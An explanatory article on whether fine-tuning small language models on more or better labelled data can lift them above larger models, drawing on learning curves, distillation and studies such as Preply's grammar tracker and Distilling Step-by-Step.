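# Can more and better labelled data lift a smaller language model above a larger one?

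## What it means for a smaller model to overtake a larger one

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Some of the models discussed below have fewer than 100 million parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A larger model usually scores higher than a smaller one on the same test, but it also costs more to run. Anyone with a fixed task, such as sorting email or marking grammar mistakes in a transcript, therefore has a reason to try a small model first and train it on more or cleaner examples until it catches up.

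People disagree about whether a small model can catch up with a large one, let alone pass it, partly because they have different comparisons in mind. A small model trained on thousands of labelled examples may beat a large model that was given none, but still lose to it once both have trained on the same examples.

### Training, labels and learning curves

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this involves running the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Someone who wants a model to sort email almost always takes a pretrained model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples of that task. A few hundred or a few thousand examples may be enough. Each labelled example pairs an input with the answer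 the model should give, such as an email and its category. A person or another model can write the answer.

The alternative to fine-tuning is prompting, where the user puts instructions, and perhaps a few worked examples, into the input text and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

A learning curve plots a model's score, or its error, on examples it has not trained on against the number of labelled training examples. The marginal gain is the improvement from one further batch, usually stated per doubling of the data because the hundredth label tends to matter far more than the ten-thousandth. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide for developers, suggests estimating this gain by fine-tuning once on all the data and once on half, then comparing the results. The guide's rule of thumb is that each further doubling brings a similar improvement, which can hold only over part of the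 curve because no score can exceed 100%.

Many curves flatten instead. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review the formulas that researchers have fitted to them, and a frequent good fit is

error = a·n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples. The term c is the floor, the error that a model of a given size approaches but does not pass however many examples it gets. The other term is the excess over the floor: a sets how large it is and b how fast it shrinks. With b = 0.5, four times the data halve the excess. Viering and Loog treat this formula as a good candidate and no more, since some curves follow an exponential better and some get worse with more data. In an experiment by Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, a small model's accuracy at sorting one person's email rose from 49.3% with 50 labels to 78.5% with 400, then slipped to 74.1% with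 all 587 (on a test of only 135 emails, so the slip is a matter of six messages).

Some of the error floor comes from the labels rather than the model. According to OpenAI's guide, if the people who wrote the labels agreed with each other on only 70% of the answers, the fine-tuned model will probably not do better than 70%. The same limit would apply to a larger model, so only the part of the floor that falls as parameters increase can keep a small model below a large one.

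### Two senses of "distilled"

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student usually remains less powerful, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. But people call a model "distilled" in two situations, which bear on this subject quite differently.

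Sometimes "a smaller model" means a distilled checkpoint, a ready-made small model for general use. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe a well-known example in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. They started from BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters, and kept every other layer. They then trained the remaining 66 million parameters on BERT's pretraining text, using BERT-base's probabilities for each hidden word as part of the target. This training was not specific to any task, so users still have to fine-tune DistilBERT on labelled data.

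Sometimes the smaller model has been fine-tuned on answers that a larger model, the teacher, wrote for the task itself. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) describes a grammar tracker built this way for the tutoring platform Preply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced or reviewed the annotations on about 187,000 training items, and small models learned from them. Because the labels come from the teacher, a good result reflects the large model's ability as well as the quantity of data.

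Sanh and colleagues also combined labels with a teacher when fine-tuning DistilBERT on SQuAD, a test in which the model must find the answer to a question inside a passage. DistilBERT reached an F1 score of 85.8 when fine-tuned on the labels alone (F1 here measures word overlap with the right answer). It reached 86.9 when a fine-tuned BERT acted as teacher a second time, during fine-tuning. BERT-base scored 88.5, so the extra teaching closed 1.1 points of the 2.7-point gap.

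### Four comparisons

When someone reports that a small model beat a large one, the claim may rest on any of these:

- (a) The small model is fine-tuned and the large one is only prompted.
- (b) Both are fine-tuned, the small model on many labels and the large one on few.
- (c) Both are fine-tuned on the same labels.
- (d) Both are fine-tuned, the small model on clean labels and the large one on noisy ones, meaning labels with many mistakes in them.

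Only (c) holds the data fixed and varies the size. In (a), (b) and (d) the smaller model also has better or more data, so its score reflects both differences and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Those comparisons can still be the right ones for somebody choosing between two real options.

The scores below are invented. They give the percentage of emails that two imaginary models sort correctly.

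| Training data for the task | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 35 | 72 |
| 250 clean labels | 64 | 80 |
| 1,000 clean labels | 76 | 86 |
| 4,000 clean labels | 82 | 89 |
| 4,000 labels, one in five wrong | 73 | 80 |

With 4,000 clean labels, the small model gets 82% right. This beats the prompted large model, which gets 72% (comparison (a)), and 1,000 labels would have been enough to beat it. The small model also beats the large model fine-tuned on 250 labels (b) and the large model fine-tuned on the faulty labels (d), which both get 80%. Under (c), it scores lower than the large model in every row.

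The three rows of clean labels follow the formula above, with b = 0.5 for both models. The small model's error is about 12 + 380/√n percent and the large model's is about 8 + 190/√n percent. Going from 250 to 1,000 labels cuts the small model's error by 12 points and the large model's by 6; going from 1,000 to 4,000 cuts them by 6 and 3. Each doubling of the labels therefore cuts the small model's error by twice as many points, but the small model never catches up because its error floor is 12% and the large model's is 8%.

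By the same arithmetic, the number of labels the small model needs in (b) rises quickly. It needs about 36,000 to match the large model with 1,000. Once the large model has roughly 2,250, its error drops below 12% and the small model can't match it with any number of labels. These results depend on the assumption that the small model has the higher floor. With equal floors, it could always match a large model whose label count stayed fixed, given enough labels of its own. With a lower floor, it would eventually overtake the large model in (c) as well.

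### The same comparisons in real experiments

A real experiment by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) comes close to the invented pattern. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, they asked models to work out from source code which functions call which others when a program runs. They tested three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, first with prompting alone and then after fine-tuning each on the same 8,454 programs. The scores are again F1, which here combines the share of predicted calls that are real with the share of real calls that the model found.

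| Parameters | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 9.5 | 65.1 |
| 7 billion | 27.1 | 68.4 |
| 32 billion | 46.6 | 71.2 |

Under (a), the fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model beats the prompted 32-billion-parameter model by 18.5 points. It also narrowly beats prompted Claude Sonnet 4.6 (64.5) and GPT-5.4 (60.0), but not Claude Opus 4.6 (72.9). Under (c), it loses to the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model by 6.1 points, even though fine-tuning raised its score more than twice as much. The correct calls used as labels came from running the programs, but GPT-5.4 wrote the step-by-step explanations that accompanied them in training, so this is partly distillation in the second sense.

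Published claims often rest on (a). One practical reason is that the owners of the largest models mostly sell access to them as a service, and customers can fine-tune them only if the owner offers it. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. For many buyers, (c) is not available with the largest models, so they must choose between a fine-tuned small model and a prompted large one.

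Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of (b) in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*. They fine-tuned several sizes of Google's T5 model on between 32 and 2,048 examples, averaging the results over five random samples of each quantity. On a version of the Natural Questions dataset in which the answer appears in a passage, the 800-million-parameter T5-L scored 79.4 with 2,048 examples, while the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL scored 75.1 with 128. But T5-XL scored 80.6 with 512 examples and 82.0 with 2,048, so T5-L loses on (b) when T5-XL has 512 examples, and it also loses on (c).

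The evidence for (d) is weaker. Celikik and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model on annotations that GPT-5.4 had reviewed and automatic checks had filtered. On their harder test, it reached 82.6% precision (the share of its annotations that were right) and 80.9% recall (the share of the right annotations that it found). A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the raw annotations reached 52.5% precision and 42.0% recall. However, Celikik and colleagues caution that they used different prompts and training settings for the two sizes. The curated data also included about 90,000 synthetic records, so cleaner labels are one of several factors in the result.

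Older work on learning curves gives some reason to doubt that adding labels for both models will eventually favour the smaller one, even if it has more to gain. Viering and Loog describe a study that compared logistic regression, a simple method, with decision trees, a more complex one, on 36 datasets. The two curves crossed in 15 of them, with the simple method ahead on small samples and the complex one ahead on large samples. The result carries over only weakly to pretrained language models, which have already learned a great deal before they are trained on the labels.

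### Why the ranking matters

When a smaller model overtakes a larger one, the benefit is mainly financial. A buyer pays for a batch of labels once but pays for a larger model at every use, often by the token, as the USCC glossary explains. At Preply, the fine-tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model cut the recurring cost of grammar detection to 6.2% of GPT-5.4's.

Suppose 4,000 labels cost $2,000 and the small model saves a fifth of a cent per email. The labels pay for themselves after a million emails. A company that sorts a million emails a month would recover the money in the first month, while a small office that sorts 10,000 a year would need a century. If the categories change, the old labels lose their value and the buyer has to collect new ones, so it takes more emails to break even.

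Researchers take three broad positions on whether labels can reverse the ranking. The first is that enough good labels can put a small model ahead. Preply's grammar tracker, which outscored prompted GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, supports this view. The second is that model size sets a limit. Li and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on 8,454 programs can give a model an ability to reason about code that it lacks, even though their smallest model gained 55.6 points. The third is that the answer depends on the task. The clearest example comes from Kirstain and colleagues. When they removed the passage and made the models answer the same questions from memory, T5-L scored 11.8 with 2,048 examples, while the larger T5-XL scored 14.7 with only 32.

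## The case that labelled data can put a small model ahead

People who favour small models start from the idea that a model deployed for one job needs only enough capacity for that job, which makes most of a large model's capacity irrelevant. A program that sorts email, for example, doesn't need to know French history or how to write Python. A large language model can handle both, and its user pays for that breadth with every email.

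To get ahead of a large model, rather than just level with it, a small model needs information that the large one lacks, and labels can supply it. Suppose an office files every complaint that mentions a refund under "billing", even when the customer is mainly angry about a late delivery. General knowledge would not lead a model to that rule. The office could write it into a prompt, but the staff may follow dozens of such conventions and would struggle to list them all. A model can learn them from a few thousand emails that the staff have already sorted. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the more general claim that fine-tuning turns a generalist into a specialist, which often lets smaller models outperform larger ones on specific tasks.

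The argument can fail if the task needs abilities that only the larger model has, or if someone manages to put the conventions into the prompt.

### Grammar annotation at Preply

The grammar tracker that Celikik and colleagues built for Preply is a good test because its task is narrow and has many conventions. The model receives something a learner said in a lesson and a version corrected by another language model. It has to identify which of 34 grammar concepts the learner attempted, copy the exact words that show each one, mark each use as correct or incorrect, and briefly explain the incorrect ones.

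Copying the exact words is harder than it sounds because someone has to decide where each stretch of text begins and ends. For instance, the evidence for a past perfect could reasonably include or omit the subject of the verb, but a model that makes the wrong choice gets no credit.

In a pilot, Preply used GPT-5.4 with a 3,810-token prompt that set out the concepts, rules and examples. To make training data, the team had GPT-5.4 review 100,000 records from the pilot, this time with hints from a grammar parser and a list of the differences between the learner's sentence and the correction. A program then rejected annotations that broke the rules, such as those quoting words that did not appear in the sentence. The team also had GPT-5.4 write synthetic sentences, many chosen to cover rare concepts and learner errors.

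They fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 on the result and tested them on 689 everyday utterances and 2,977 harder ones, most of which contained errors. Two people annotated each utterance independently, and a third settled disagreements. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Model | Everyday test, concept only | Everyday test, everything must match | Harder test, everything must match |
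|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 82.3 / 76.4 | 67.8 / 62.9 | 67.0 / 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 87.7 / 89.7 | 74.4 / 76.0 | 75.0 / 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, fine-tuned | 91.3 / 93.8 | 81.3 / 83.5 | 80.8 / 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, fine-tuned | 91.7 / 94.4 | 82.7 / 85.2 | 82.6 / 80.9 |

On the everyday test, the 0.8-billion-parameter model led GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.7 points of recall when it only had to name the concept. The lead grew to 8.0 points when the exact words also had to match, and to 9.1 when everything had to be right, including the verdict on whether the use was correct. Most of the increase came from matching the exact words, where Preply's own conventions matter most.

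In a further check, GPT-5.5 wrote and annotated 200 new sentences, using different rules from Preply's about where the quoted words begin and end. The small model's F1 score for exact words fell from 87.6 to 62.9, although it named concepts as well as before. It had learned Preply's rules, which were of little use for following different ones.

Quantity alone would not have put the small model ahead of GPT-5.4. Celikik and colleagues also trained both sizes on GPT-5.4's raw annotations, with the same prompts and the same number of training updates. Trained this way, the 0.8-billion-parameter model found 40.9% of the right annotations on the harder test, compared with 58.7% for prompted GPT-5.4. The full pipeline, in which the team reviewed, filtered and added to the data, raised the small model's recall to 80.9% overall and from 21% to 67% for the nine rarest concepts. The experiment does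 not separate the contributions of those steps.

Without fine-tuning, the small models often produced output that a program could not parse. This happened on 75% to 92% of examples, depending on the test, for the 0.8-billion-parameter model, and on 27% to 33% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning therefore had to teach them the output format as well as the grammar, and it did not always succeed. An older Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained with the same recipe as the 0.8-billion-parameter one, but still produced unparseable output on 57% of the harder test. Its older generation may explain this as much as its smaller size.

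The small models also did no better than GPT-5.4 on the explanations, the only part of the task that requires free writing. After human review, about 95% of each model's explanations were acceptable.

### What if the large model had the labels?

The obvious objection is that Preply's result is a win under comparison (a). The small models had been trained on about 187,000 annotated items, while GPT-5.6 Sol had only a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol might well have won if Preply had been able to fine-tune it on the same items, and the study does not rule this out.

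Defenders of small models can reply that customers seldom have the option of training both models on the same data, because they often can't fine-tune the largest ones. Even when they can, the fine-tuned model may cost too much to run. Preply restricted its pilot to a small fraction of learners because running GPT-5.4 for everyone would have far exceeded the budget. These are good reasons to choose a small model, but they don't show that it would beat a large one trained on the same data.

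Another, cheaper way to give a large model some labels is to put them in its prompt. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OraclePhys* on a structural engineering problem, where the model reads a description of a steel frame under a sideways load and must predict which storey will deform the most. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 4,000 frames labelled by a physics simulation, then trained it further on harder ones. On 150 hard test frames, all taller than those in the original training set, the Qwen3 model picked the right storey 73% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 50% with instructions alone and 43% with 32 labelled examples in its prompt, a drop small enough to be chance. A simple formula in 30 lines of code got 45%.

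Here the labels taught a skill rather than a set of conventions, so the case for small models doesn't rest entirely on teaching conventions. But 32 examples are a tiny share of 4,000, and the team did not try hundreds. They also acknowledge that a large model with software tools would probably solve the task. The task was unusually narrow, because all the frames came from one text template.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, make the objection harder to dismiss. They worked with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers multiple-choice questions about a text without any training on the task. On 13 tasks, they measured the gap between Jev with a plain prompt and the specialised method from a published paper. They then asked how much of that gap 500 labels could close, with a further set of labelled examples for validation:

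| Use of the 500 labels | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small text classifier such as RoBERTa | 59% |
| Rewriting Jev's questions and calibrating its answers | 72% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters | 97% |

The labels helped a general-purpose model at least as much as they helped a small classifier, even when nobody changed the general-purpose model's parameters. The search for better questions cost a median of $1.66. Someone who has only a few hundred labels and can't fine-tune a large model may therefore do better to use them to improve its prompt. Preply had several hundred times as many labels, far more than a prompt could hold.

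### Conventions that prompts leave out

The same study offers the best evidence on how often unstated conventions are the problem. Šuppa and Kopčan ran Jev on 46 test sets from recent language-processing papers, prompting it with each paper's own label definitions. Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the paper's labelled data.

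The researchers then looked for the main cause of each of the 34 shortfalls and judged it to be an unstated convention in 18. In one dataset of hateful posts, for example, the annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, which nobody could guess from the name. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Cloudflare's Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that takes the same kind of question, also fell short on every test set in this group that the researchers ran it on.

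The count of 18 is rough, because a language model drafted the causes and one of the two researchers checked them. In a more direct test, the researchers wrote the missing conventions into the prompt, and the average score rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the fully rewritten questions. The conventions may matter less than the count suggests, or stating a rule in words may be a poor way to get a model to follow it.

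Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found signs of the latter. They took three sets of political texts, each with a codebook that defines its categories, and shuffled the definitions, so that the label "rally" might come with the definition of another kind of protest. A model that followed the codebook would switch labels to match. Mistral-7B did so for only 3% to 13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept the original label for 21% to 56%. Labelled examples had far more influence. With the proper definitions restored, adding 20 similar, labelled texts to the prompt raised Mistral's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77 on a dataset about political violence in Pakistan. The score of Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger, rose from 0.70 to 0.81.

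This supports the idea that examples can convey what a written definition does not. Fine-tuning made two models more likely to reproduce the original labels on all three datasets, but it reliably improved their use of the shuffled definitions in only one of the six cases. The drawback is that a fine-tuned model picks up the annotators' habits, so if the office later redefines "billing", a new sentence in the prompt may not change its behaviour. The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, so today's strongest models may follow written definitions better.

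People also have trouble working from written rules alone. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) points out that new human annotators usually need training beyond the guidelines, and treats this as evidence that the guidelines are incomplete. It proposes adding the lessons from that training to the guidelines. If projects could do this thoroughly, prompted models would lose less accuracy to unstated conventions.

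Some of the advantage of fine-tuning can come from simply keeping a model to the permitted answers. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a fine-tuned model led prompted frontier models by 15 to 20 points on a benchmark with 51 fixed subcategories, and by 7.4 points on a separate set of real data. GPT-5 did worse partly because it made up subcategory names that were not on the list. Software that restricts a model to the permitted names could presumably recover some of those points without any labelled data.

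### How much capacity a single task uses

The other half of the argument is that extra parameters are wasted on a narrow task. Testing this requires giving models of different sizes the same labels, as in comparison (c). Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) did this in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* for relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them, such as employer and employee. They trained small models on up to 200,000 examples pooled from seven datasets and compared them with prompted frontier models.

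Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an average F1 of 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The version of Qwen2.5 with six times as many parameters scored 0.82 after the same training, so the extra parameters did not improve the score. RoBERTa, with 125 million parameters, scored 0.83 when the researchers trained it separately for each dataset.

The half-billion-parameter model's lead over GPT-5.4 depends on the set-up. The small model had two worked examples in its prompt, in training and in testing, while the frontier models had none. When Christou and Tsoumakas trained and tested it without examples, it scored 0.71, barely above GPT-5.4. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.82 under those conditions and beat both frontier models on all seven datasets. GPT-5.4 also ran at its default setting, without extended reasoning. Christou and Tsoumakas caution that their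 result does not mean that small models are intrinsically stronger.

*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) found a similar tie between models much further apart in size. It compared Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and CodeBERT, with 125 million, after fine-tuning both on 16,000 labelled software bug reports. Neither was clearly better, as the results are consistent with a lead of up to 0.032 for Llama or 0.017 for CodeBERT. Each model was trained only once, so repeating the training might change the result slightly.

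If the extra capacity really is irrelevant, we should expect a tie under (c). For the smaller model to win outright on the same labels, the larger one has to make worse use of them. This may have happened in *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026), which tested models on predicting an action from the contents of a screen. Fine-tuning lifted the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL far above prompted Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A larger Gemma model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored about the same as those two prompted models. The paper attributes this to a poor match between the training recipe and that Gemma model, and suggests that more data or a stronger fine-tuning method might have helped it.

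### Where fine-tuned models lost

A small model trained on thousands of labels can also fail to beat a prompted large one. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 10,000 Reddit posts to tell which of four mental health forums a post came from. Its F1 score on posts from the anxiety forum was 0.812, narrowly above prompted GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below prompted Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846). Whether the small model came out ahead therefore depended on which large model it was compared with.

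Even the narrow win is doubtful. GPT-5.6 Luna gave an answer outside the four permitted labels on 15% of posts, and the researchers counted all of these as wrong. More seriously, 69% of the anxiety posts contained the word "anxiety" or a close variant. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions from all the posts, the fine-tuned model dropped to 0.559 while GPT-5.6 Luna dropped only to 0.720. The small model seems to have learned a shortcut that suited the labels, which recorded where someone had posted and not whether they were anxious. An early-warning system would need to work for people who have not yet named their condition, and there the shortcut fails. (They did not run Claude Sonnet 5 on the edited posts.)

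The case for specialization depends on labels carrying information that the large model doesn't have. In this case, some of that information was an accidental result of how the researchers' dataset was created, and it made the small model look better than it was.

In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), fine-tuning raised the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on essay scoring from 0.222 to 0.353. The best fine-tuned model performed about as well as GPT-5-mini and came close to larger proprietary models, but did not overtake them.

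Specialization also helps less when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers and concluded that prompting a large model is the better choice when the only available training data come from a different domain. A company could run into the same problem if the kind of email it receives changes.

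### Distilling Step-by-Step

Fine-tuned T5 models had already outscored prompted GPT-3, a much larger model, on some tests when Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) compared T5 with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*. They wanted to get more out of each training example by adding a rationale, a few sentences that explain the answer. For a question about how much more carpet a room needs, the rationale might include the fact that area is length times width, which a small model might otherwise need many examples to learn.

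The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write about ten worked examples, each with a question, a rationale and an answer.
2. They put these into PaLM's prompt and have it write a rationale and an answer for every question in the training set.
3. They train T5 on two tasks at once. One marker at the start of the input tells it to give the answer, and another tells it to produce PaLM's rationale.
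4. Once T5 is in use, they ask it only for the answer, so it needs neither PaLM nor the time to write a rationale.

In training, T5 minimises

total loss = label loss + λ · rationale loss

where each loss measures how far T5's output is from its target and λ sets the weight of the rationales. The target answers can come from people or, if there are no human labels, from PaLM. Small reasoning models that learn from a larger model's written solutions are close relatives of this method.

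The researchers tried it on four tests. In e-SNLI and ANLI, the model must judge whether one statement follows from another. CQA consists of commonsense questions, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems. For each test, the table shows the smallest T5 that beat PaLM, which was given worked examples in its prompt but was not fine-tuned.

| Test | With human labels | With PaLM's labels only |
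|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 220 million (over 2,000 times smaller) | 220 million (over 2,000 times smaller) |
| ANLI | 770 million (over 700 times smaller) | 11 billion (over 45 times smaller) |
| CQA | 11 billion (over 45 times smaller) | 11 billion (over 45 times smaller) |
| SVAMP | 770 million (over 700 times smaller) | None |

The failure on SVAMP occurred only without human labels. Hsieh and colleagues suspected that the dataset, at 800 examples, was too small. They added 2,305 problems from ASDiv, a similar dataset, again without human answers, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 then matched PaLM. The extra data closed the gap, though a teacher model had to annotate it.

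On e-SNLI, the 220-million-parameter T5 needed only 0.1% of the training set, or about 550 examples, to beat PaLM. On ANLI, the 770-million-parameter model needed 80% of the roughly 17,000 examples to beat PaLM, and ordinary fine-tuning on all of them was not enough. With human labels, the rationales raised the 220-million-parameter model's accuracy from 43.6% to 49.6% on ANLI, but by only about one point on e-SNLI and CQA.

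PaLM had not trained on the labels, so these wins also fall under comparison (a). Hsieh and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training a 220-million-parameter T5 on the labels to read PaLM's output and choose the final answer. With human labels available, their small models beat this combination on all four tests. However, PaLM's own parameters were unchanged. In a footnote, the researchers accept that other ways of tuning the large model might do better, and say they left these out because of the massive resources required.

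## The case that model size sets a limit

Hsieh and colleagues did not test how PaLM would score after fine-tuning on the same examples as T5. People who think that model size sets a limit consider this the comparison that matters, because the same labels can train either model. An office that has sorted 4,000 emails, for example, can fine-tune both a small model and a large one on them. If the large model then scores higher, the labels have improved the small model but not lifted it above the large one.

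Supporters of this view also think that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already there. Because a small model has learned less in pretraining, they expect fine-tuning to bring out less.

### Giving both models the same labels

One would expect the large model to stay ahead under comparison (c) because it usually starts with a higher score. In principle, it can also do whatever a smaller model of the same design can do, since training could leave its extra parameters unused. The small model can overtake it only if the same labels raise the small model's score more, by a margin larger than the initial gap.

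The argument is weak because it holds only "in principle". Training does not always find the best settings for a large model, and on an easy task both sizes may reach the same ceiling. The argument therefore needs evidence from fine-tuning several sizes of one model family on the same data.

In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Llama, from 1 to 8 billion. For each of four datasets from business customers, they trained every model for one pass through the same 5,000 examples, trying a range of settings each time. They measured validation loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text in examples it has not trained on. At each model's best settings, the loss fell with every step up in size, on all four datasets and in both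 families.

On two of the datasets, the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models also received up to three times as many examples. The loss fell for all three, but how much it fell depended more on the dataset than on the model's size, so the extra data gave the smallest model no obvious way to catch up.

A lower loss does not always mean better output, however. After fine-tuning, the researchers ran the customers' own quality tests on only two models, both with 8 billion parameters. For each model, lower loss generally went with better output. But before fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks and still did worse on the quality tests. The unbroken ranking is by loss. Quality probably follows the same order within a model family, but this is unproven.

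In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) measured accuracy instead, and used far more data. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters on the same 13 million multiple-choice decisions, plus a smaller set of examples for a related task. The models got 83.5%, 85.0% and 86.9% of the test decisions right. Even with 13 million labels, the smallest model scored 3.4 points below the largest. They trained each size only once, so chance may explain part of the differences.

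Smaller models do sometimes nearly match or slightly beat larger ones. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models to predict each participant's next choice, using 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. An 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a loss of 0.517, slightly better than the 0.524 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the same data. But the larger model's original parameters were stored in a compressed, less precise format.

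In another reversal, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters (0.513) slightly outperformed one with 14 billion (0.516). Both were fine-tuned on the same data, but their training differed. The study trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and the small model's adapter had sixteen times the rank, which sets how much an adapter can learn.

With equal adapters, the larger models still did better, but how much better depended heavily on the test. The table shows how much lower the loss was for a model with ten times as many parameters.

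| Family and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new people in familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3, new people in familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the large model's advantage on familiar experiments but little of it on new ones. People's choices are partly random, and no model can predict the random part, so models of all sizes may have been close to the best possible score on familiar experiments. The first two rows are a better guide for an office whose emails hardly change from year to year, and the last two for one that keeps getting new kinds of email.

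On some tasks, size hardly matters. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (2026) tested models on predicting the next step in a business process. Within most model families, every size scored about the same, and in a family of distilled models the larger ones did worse. The smaller of Preply's two grammar models scored a point or two higher than the larger, after somewhat different training. These results show that the larger model does not always win under (c), but they are much weaker evidence that a small model can win by a useful margin.

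### When labels are scarce

The equal-data argument also depends on the large model having enough labels to learn from. With very few, it may overfit, learning accidental features of the training examples that do not carry over to new ones. A small model has less capacity to do this. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) reports such a case in image recognition, where smaller versions of the YOLO11 object detector beat larger ones because data were scarce.

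This exception gives little reason to expect that collecting more labels will lift a small model above a larger one. The smallest detector led when data were scarce, but when the researchers went from half of their training data to all of it, its score rose by 0.007 and a large detector's rose by 0.025 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The older comparison of logistic regression with decision trees showed a similar pattern.

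Language models seem less affected by this problem if training is stopped in time. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studied pretraining with a limited supply of text in a particular language or subject. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but their lowest loss was still better than the small models' lowest. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that in fine-tuning, too, larger models generally did better on the test but deteriorated more when training went on too long.

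Yan and Guo found that size helped most in the subjects with the least training data. Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters added 9.0 points in law and 6.4 in finance, compared with 1.9 overall. Having few examples in one subject matters less when the model has millions from others, so these results may not apply when there are only a few dozen labels in total.

### What fine-tuning adds

Doubt about fine-tuning itself became prominent in 2023. Developers had begun to fine-tune small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, gathered from shared conversations and other public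 sources.

Human raters liked the results. In blind comparisons, they judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data did not help, while a larger base model did. (GPT-2 is also an older model than LLaMA, so the full range of sizes mixes two causes. The two LLaMA models make a cleaner comparison.)

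The raters had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also used one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on 150 million tokens. The fine-tuned model's answers looked like ChatGPT's but were less often correct.

Data tailored to the test worked better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in Natural Questions, a test the models had to answer from memory. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on it.

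| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

In the last row, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model beats the 13-billion-parameter model that was not fine-tuned by 22 to 20, which is a win under comparison (a). But when both are fine-tuned on the same data, the smaller model loses by 5 points, up from 3 before fine-tuning, because the larger model gained more from the same examples.

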